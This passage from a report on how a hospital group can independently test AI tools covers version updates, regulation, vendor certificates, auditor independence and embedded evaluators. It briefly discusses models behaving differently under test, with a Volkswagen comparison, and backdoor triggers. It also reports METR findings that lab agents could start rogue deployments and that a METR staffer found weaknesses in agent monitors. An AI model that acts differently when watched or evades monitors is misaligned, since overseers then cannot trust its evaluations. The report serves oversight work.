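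The 0.1% figure also applies only to notes like the ones tested. If 30 of the 3,000 notes are about children, a clean result shows only that the rate for children is below about 10%. The department should test extra notes from small patient groups and report their results separately. The calculation gives no information about a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the notes.

New versions can arrive faster than the hospital can test them. Yu and colleagues note that Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within three and a half months in 2026. A six-week check would often end after a newer version was out. The hospital can stay on the version it approved until there is a security reason to move, a large improvement, or a retirement date, and then test whichever version it would use next. Because a retirement notice can leave little time for testing, the hospital needs to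 have the test notes and the people to mark the summaries ready beforehand.

### Plans for change in US law

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can get future changes approved in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. FDA staff review the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes in the agreed way without new applications. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, a change outside the plan, or one made differently from how the plan prescribes, can require a new submission.

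The vendor of the hospital's X-ray reader might have a plan that lets it retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one. The vendor couldn't use that plan to start offering the tool for children. The FDA checks the plan once, and the vendor then tests each change itself and decides whether it passes. The hospital therefore gets supplier assurance about each new version, though a regulator has reviewed the criteria.

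A plan of this kind is hard to write if the device depends on someone else's model, since the maker can't describe changes that OpenAI or Google hasn't yet decided on. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it asks whether monitoring after release should also cover the underlying model (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). The paper doesn't set any rules, and comments closed on 19 October.

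The summariser may not count as a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA treats some clinical decision support software as outside its rules, depending partly on how far a professional can evaluate the output independently. If the summariser falls outside those rules, nobody checks a new version unless the hospital arranges it.

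### Substantial modification in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Other changes do not require a new assessment. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them at the original assessment.

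For AI in products such as medical devices, an outside organisation approved by the authorities, called a notified body, takes part in the assessment. For most of the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, providers assess their own systems. In either case, the provider is usually the first to decide whether a change is substantial. A hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk tool becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on these duties.

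It is often unclear whether a change is substantial. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a high-risk tool with a newer version, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. Whether that change is substantial depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it, so a vendor has reason to define that assessment broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

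CERRE also describes a hospital where a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery feeds two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that warns when a patient deteriorates on the ward. An update improves the risk scores for elderly patients and stays within the vendor's plan, so it is probably not substantial. But the other two tools were tested with the old scores, and the warning tool may now miss patients even though it has not changed. None of the three vendors has a duty to test the combination before the update goes live. The hospital is best placed to do so because only it has all three tools.

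These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason, since only one had been published by then. Systems already on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A vendor could therefore keep an old X-ray reader outside the rules by avoiding major improvements to it.

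### Security fixes that cannot wait

If attackers have a 1% chance per day of getting in through a known flaw, delaying the fix for two weeks of testing adds a 13% risk of a break-in. That is probably worse for patients than slightly worse summaries.

Most security fixes change libraries, drivers and other ordinary software, not the model's weights. The hospital can install the fix on a spare machine, run the existing weights on its standard set of 300 notes overnight and compare the summaries with the stored ones. If none is spoiled, the fix probably spoils fewer than 1% of summaries. The person on call can then release it, but the approval lapses unless the department finishes the other tests within two weeks. If even one night is too long to wait, staff can disconnect the summariser and read the full notes.

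This is much harder if a vendor delivers the fix only as part of a new model version, because the hospital would have to choose between a known security flaw and an untested model. Its contracts should require vendors to supply security fixes separately wherever possible. The law is unlikely to prevent this, since the Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

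### Pooled testing for small buyers

A single hospital may not have 820 hours of clinicians' time for one comparison. Ten hospitals that use the same model could share the work, with each marking 820 notes per version. Together they could detect a one-point fall, and each could detect a fall from 95% to about 91.5% on its own notes. The notes needn't leave each hospital, because the group only has to exchange marks.

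The main weakness of pooling is that the hospitals may use different instructions. The same update made GPT-5 Mini better with one set of instructions and worse with another, so a good joint result might not hold for a hospital with an unusual set-up. Each hospital would still have to run a smaller test of its own tool, perhaps on 430 notes, which can reveal a five-point fall. The group would also need funding that doesn't come from the vendors, and it would have to guard the test notes, because a leak would spoil the test for all ten hospitals.

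### Models that behave differently under test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A language model might behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model summarised notes more carefully under test, a high score would be less reassuring, though this finding doesn't show that models do so.

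The hospital can make its tests hard to recognise by using real past notes, which look like ordinary work, rather than a neat set of invented patients with one allergy each. With a hosted model, the hospital should send the tests through the same account and at the same times of day as its daily requests, because a supplier could otherwise give a known tester better service. During the two weeks when the new version runs in the background, it handles the same notes as the version that doctors are using, so nothing in the notes marks them as a test. If it makes many more mistakes in those weeks than on the test notes, the department should find out why before any ward uses it. These checks would still miss a trigger that the producer had planted to act only after a certain date.

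## Why supplier assurance does not replace independent assurance

Testing every new version takes clinicians' time, and the hospital group's vendors will offer documents as a way to save some of it. If the purchasing department asks the firm behind the letter-writing tool whether the tool is safe, it will probably get a completed questionnaire, an auditor's report on the firm's security and perhaps a certificate for how the firm manages AI. Nearly all of this is supplier assurance, because the vendor wrote it, commissioned it or paid for it. Even if every page is accurate, the hospital still will not know whether the current version writes acceptable letters to its own patients.

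### What each kind of evidence covers

A vendor hires an accountant to write its SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to the trade site TechInformed. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the vendor had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

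ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility for them. A certification body audits the organisation against the standard and issues the certificate. A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model and reports its own tests of it.

| Evidence | What it attests | Who pays | What it misses |
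|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | the vendor's answers on one day | the vendor | whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | an accountant's opinion on the firm's controls | the vendor | how well the model does its job |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | that the firm has a system for managing AI | the vendor | whether a given model is accurate or safe |
| Bill of materials | which components the author listed | the vendor | unlisted components, and faults in listed ones |
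| Signed provenance | who made a statement about a file, and that nobody has changed it since | the producer | whether the statement is true |
| System card | the developer's tests of a model before release | the developer | the buyer's tasks, and later changes around the model |
| Embedded evaluator's report | what outsiders found inside the developer | the evaluator's funders, or the developer | the buyer's tasks, and anything outside the agreed scope |
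| Buyer's own test | how one version did on the buyer's work | the buyer | rare faults, hidden triggers and later changes |

Only the sources in the last two rows can provide independent assurance, and they don't always do so. An evaluator might depend on the developer's money, and the hospital's test is weaker evidence if the team that wants the update runs it.

### Why accurate evidence can leave the question open

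The case for independent assurance holds even when vendors are honest, because their documents cover only part of what a customer needs to know. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate describes a firm, and a firm with excellent password rules can still sell a tool that leaves out drug allergies. A system card describes a model only as the developer tested it. When faults in Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025, the model's name and weights stayed the same, so nothing in its system card could have warned a customer.

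Security reports go out of date too. If the letter-writing vendor's Type 2 report covers January to June and the hospital reads it in November, the report gives no evidence about July to October. Vendors often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", their own signed statement that nothing important has changed.

The next difficulty is that the buyer's risk depends on the buyer's use. Suppose a vendor correctly reports that 97% of its tool's summaries are free of serious mistakes. The figure is 98% for adults and 88% for children, and children make up a tenth of the vendor's test notes:

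0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 88% = 97%

A children's ward that relied on the 97% figure would get four times as many faulty summaries as it expected. The vendor could help by reporting results for the two groups separately, but it can't test every mix of patients, forms and local abbreviations its customers have.

The supplier also has an interest in the result, which can distort the evidence even if every number is correct. If a supplier pays five laboratories to mark 200 letters each, and the tool really gets 90% of letters right, the results will typically vary by chance by about two points either way, and the best of the five will average about 92.5%. A supplier that publishes only the best result overstates its tool's accuracy.

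Suppliers also have a reason to be careful, since customers leave a firm whose claims turn out to be wrong. This incentive works fairly well for faults that customers notice, such as outages. It works badly for an omitted allergy, which a doctor may never trace back to the summariser, and worse for a vulnerability that only an attacker knows about. Those are the faults for which the hospital most needs evidence from someone who doesn't gain from a good result.

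### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for checking systems, software and hardware, divides independence into three parts.

*Technical independence* means that the checkers didn't help develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They use their own tests and tools where possible. If they have to share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, they test the tool first.

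*Managerial independence* means that the checkers work for a separate organisation, decide what to examine and how and when to examine it, and can report their findings without the developers' approval.

*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot stop an awkward inquiry by cutting its funding.

A checker can have one of the three kinds of independence without the others. A university department that tests the summariser on notes the vendor supplied lacks technical independence, however honest its staff are. If the contract lets the vendor decide which results to release, the department lacks managerial independence. If the vendor pays for each test and can hire another university next year, the department lacks financial independence. The standard recognises weaker arrangements, including one in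 which the checkers have their own management and funding but work alongside the developers. The developers then get findings faster, but the checkers may lose some of their separate view of the system.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. The system had safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

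Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They kept the old system for about half, chosen at random, and made four changes for the others:

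- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

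Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points (80%) less likely to do so, which would leave a false-report rate of about 6%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of hiring more honest firms.

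The plants responded too. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the money and still accept a bribe. If auditors faced back-checks but were not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them clients. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own in the second year.

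### How far the trial carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when a software vendor wants a SOC 2 report, because the vendor picks the accountant, agrees a price and can hire a different one next time. The same audit firms reported differently under different payment rules, which is a reason to look at the contract before the auditor's reputation.

The measurement is harder to transfer to AI systems. A pollution reading has a legal limit and a standard instrument, so two competent teams should get similar numbers. No such instrument exists for judging a letter that a model writes to a patient. Two clinicians might disagree about the same letter, and the same model might write a different one the next day. A back-check would therefore need a second clinician to mark the stored letters from the original test, using criteria that both clinicians received beforehand.

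The ten hospitals that share a test of the summariser could pay into a fund, choose the testing department by lot from several willing departments, and have another department mark a fifth of the summaries again. If the first department had invented its marks for ten batches of notes, and each batch had an independent 20% chance of being marked again, the chance of at least one being marked again would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

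The hospitals would still lack the enforcement powers and the supply of auditors that Gujarat had. The regulator there could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the law required plants to accept an audit. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no report in a given year. A vendor can refuse an outside tester unless its contract says otherwise. More auditors wanted to join the trial than it had places for, whereas few organisations can evaluate AI systems.

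Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The trial supports changing who selects and pays AI testers, but it doesn't show whether those testers can find a hidden fault, because Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke.

### The certificates that LiteLLM displayed

When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026, the company was advertising security certificates. According to TechInformed, it claimed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, on its page for business customers. Breached.company, a security blog, saw badges for SOC 2 Type 1 and ISO 27001 on the homepage. A customer would have had to ask for the reports to check which SOC 2 type the company had.

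Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million.

By 20 March, an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver had accused Delve of fraud. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes DeepDelver as a former client. The posts allege that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used supposedly US-based auditors that were really shells for dubious foreign certification firms. They also allege that it fabricated evidence of "board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened", as quoted by Inc. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since removed Delve from its directory, which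 Kocalar described as "parting ways".

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and write the final opinions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve describes its pre-written minutes and policies as templates that customers must check and complete, and says reports resemble each other because they follow the same standards.

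A later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free repeat audits, stopped any automation that interacted with the auditors' work, and removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards. Kaushik also wrote that someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

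The allegations come from an anonymous source, and they don't show that LiteLLM's own certificates were false. But Delve's description of its service is enough to raise doubts about the auditors' independence. Delve helped the customer assemble the evidence, could introduce the auditor, and ran the platform on which the auditor read the evidence. Customers also received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. Giving customers a draft may be less odd than it sounds, because every SOC 2 report includes the customer's own description of its systems.

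Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), which doesn't mention Delve, lists ways arrangements between software firms and auditors can compromise an auditor. The software firm might supply most of the auditor's clients, set the deadline, or sell the audit in a package at a price it controls. Some contracts forbid the two firms to disparage each other, or make the auditor pay for access to evidence. The AICPA's ethics code requires auditors to reduce significant threats of this kind to an acceptable level or turn down the work.

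In May the AICPA also told the accountants who review other firms' work what to look for. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one file is often not enough. If a firm's timetable looks unrealistic, reviewers should compare several of its reports, often about five, to see whether the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. The hospital could make a similar comparison of its five vendors' reports, particularly if two vendors used the same auditor.

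### Whether a sound certificate would have helped

Breached.company argues that LiteLLM's certificates were genuine, and is only partly right that audits of this type don't examine whether attackers have taken over an outside tool. SOC 2 includes a criterion on how a firm manages its suppliers, as TechInformed points out. Two of the weaknesses behind the attack, the shared build environment and the stored publishing passwords, were also in LiteLLM's own systems, where a thorough auditor could have noticed them. But a SOC 2 auditor mostly tests the controls that the firm has described, and might have found all of those in order.

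Even a strict audit can miss a failure if it checks only a sample. Suppose a company has to cancel 200 exposed keys in a year and misses one, as LiteLLM did before the October attack. An auditor who inspects 25 at random has a 12.5% chance of seeing the missed one.

The value of a certificate also depends on how often vendors with poor security get it. Suppose one vendor in five has poor security. If an auditor passes every good vendor and 90% of the poor ones, 18% of certified vendors have poor security, hardly better than the 20% before the audit. If it passes only 10% of the poor ones, the share falls to about 2%. The hospital sees the same certificate in both cases, so it has to find out who the auditor was.

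Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, suggests also asking whether the report covers the service the customer uses, how old the tests are, what has changed since, and whether the findings make sense. For example, if none of several hundred companies reports a security incident, that should arouse suspicion.

After the March attack, LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. Dholakia and Jaff add that Veria Labs checked LiteLLM's previous 20 releases for signs of tampering. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would renew its certificates with Vanta, another maker of compliance software, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since offered customers a new report, announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. These are all supplier assurance, because LiteLLM chose the firms. Mandiant's work is probably the most useful,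 since its business depends on a reputation for finding intruders.

### What US regulators expect of banks

Banks buy models too, for example to predict which borrowers will default. US regulators' 2011 guidance recommended that the people who validate a model should generally not have developed or used it and should have no stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

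The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get changes made. Standing is needed in addition to the three parts of independence in IEEE 1012, because even a fully independent tester is of little use to the hospital if the project manager can ignore the result.

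The guidance allows for a vendor withholding its code, data or methods, but the same principles apply to the product. The bank should have its own staff or outsiders validate it. The bank should also understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking whether the model remains accurate and suitable. If a vendor's model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. The hospital can't check its letters this way because nobody records whether a letter was clear, so a person has to judge them.

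A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it explains the model's limits to the people concerned and restricts or closely monitors the model's use. The hospital's rule for emergency security fixes works the same way.

The new text is looser on independence than the old. It states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", though it warns about conflicts of interest between the teams that build and validate models. The Gujarat trial gives this some support, since the auditors belonged to separate firms and still filed false reports. But the trial also suggests that rigour depends partly on who chooses and pays the reviewer, and the guidance gives banks little help with that.

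The guidance is also voluntary, so regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a credit model that a bank buys from a supplier, but not a tool that drafts the bank's letters with a hosted language model.

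In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask soon for comments on how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. On 9 July the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned. In the meantime, banks have to decide for themselves how to check such tools.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

A hospital can test the letters that a hosted model writes, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's staff know about it. Since 2025, some developers have let outsiders look into this. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has done much of this work.

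METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, assessing the company's argument about the danger of its models automating research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists the evidence METR saw: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original and updated reviews, described the changes between them, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

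METR also ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the AI agents at work inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

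The arrangements have since become more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic that month.

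OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its METR guests to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and they can call on the regulator's legal powers. Anthropic invited METR, and no law obliges it to keep doing so. Unlike METR's findings, examiners' findings about a particular bank normally stay secret.

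METR does fairly well on the three parts of independence. It designs its own methods, though it relies on the developers for access and works beside their staff. It controls what it concludes and largely what it publishes. As of 2025, it said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free model access and computing credits.

Redactions are a weakness, because a company could in principle remove the sentence that matters. METR addresses this by stating whether the missing material affects its conclusions. In its report on the four companies, it said that nothing important to the conclusions was missing except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on that, but an evaluator with little to gain is easier to trust than the company that made the redactions. A similar statement about delays would be useful, since a finding that arrives after a model's release can't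 help anyone decide whether to release it.

### The case for relying on suppliers

The people who built a system usually know it best. Anthropic's engineers found the causes of the 2025 faults, which no customer could have done from the answers alone. A developer can also run far more tests than a university department. The hospital would waste effort if it ignored a system card that lists known weaknesses and started from nothing.

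A system's makers can know it well and still miss its faults. Anthropic's own tests had missed that damage. A customer of SolarWinds, not the company itself, discovered the backdoor in SolarWinds' software. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A supplier's evidence deserves more weight when someone with the opposite interest can check it, as the Pentagon could with Anthropic's account of Claude Gov. The hospital has little chance of contradicting a vendor's description of its own servers, so it should give that description less weight.

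The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. METR is on both companies' lists, and because of this shared dependency, a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two of the largest developers at once. More evaluators would help, provided that developers don't pick the most lenient, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors. A central fund that assigned evaluators to developers would prevent this, but someone would need the authority to make developers accept them.

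Evaluators also depend on access. US government testers could run DeepSeek's models on their own machines because the weights were public. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that with their leading models unless the company agrees, and a developer that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time. Giving outsiders secure access also costs the developer money, and each extra person with access gives attackers another way in. That risk seems acceptable for six people the company has vetted, but it would grow if dozens of organisations had the same access.

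Independent evaluators can also miss things. No efficient test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in a finished model, whether METR or the hospital runs it. But an evaluator inside the company could watch a training run and record what went into it, which no customer can do. This would provide evidence that neither signatures nor tests can supply. METR's published reviews have dealt with other questions, mainly what the models can do and whether the company could control them.

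These objections don't make supplier assurance a substitute for independent assurance. If outside tests miss half of the serious faults that got past the developer, the hospital still avoids the other half. An independent test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, but a clean result from the vendor's own test has the same limits, and the vendor also has an interest in the outcome.

### Which evidence for which decision

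A questionnaire and a bill of materials are good enough to list what the hospital depends on and to decide which vendors to question further. If the contract makes the answers binding, the hospital can also hold a vendor responsible for a false answer.

SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates can help a hospital decide whether to trust a vendor with patients' data, but not whether the vendor's tool is good enough for patients. The hospital can't inspect the vendor's offices and password rules itself, so for data security it can reasonably rely on a recent report from an auditor, provided the vendor didn't find that auditor through its compliance software.

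Signed provenance helps a hospital check that other evidence applies to the model it installs. If a university department tests one file and the hospital installs another, the test result does not apply to the installed file. A matching hash shows that the two files are the same, so the hospital should record the hash in the test report. With a hosted model, it can record only the version name and also has to repeat a small test regularly.

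System cards help in choosing which models to try and what to test them for. If a developer reports that its model handles long documents poorly, the department should include plenty of long notes in its tests.

Embedded evaluators are needed for risks that no single customer can examine, such as AI agents escaping control inside a developer's organisation, or a developer training a model differently from how it claims. Their reports are mainly for governments and the public. A hospital might avoid a developer that refuses all outside access, but a favourable METR review is not evidence of how well the developer's model handles letters to patients.

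Before releasing a particular version, the hospital needs an independent test of it on the hospital's own work. Clinicians have limited time for testing, so the hospital will have to accept the vendor's figures for some tools. It could start by accepting them for billing codes, where staff can correct mistakes later, and have clinicians test the summariser and the message-sorting tool.
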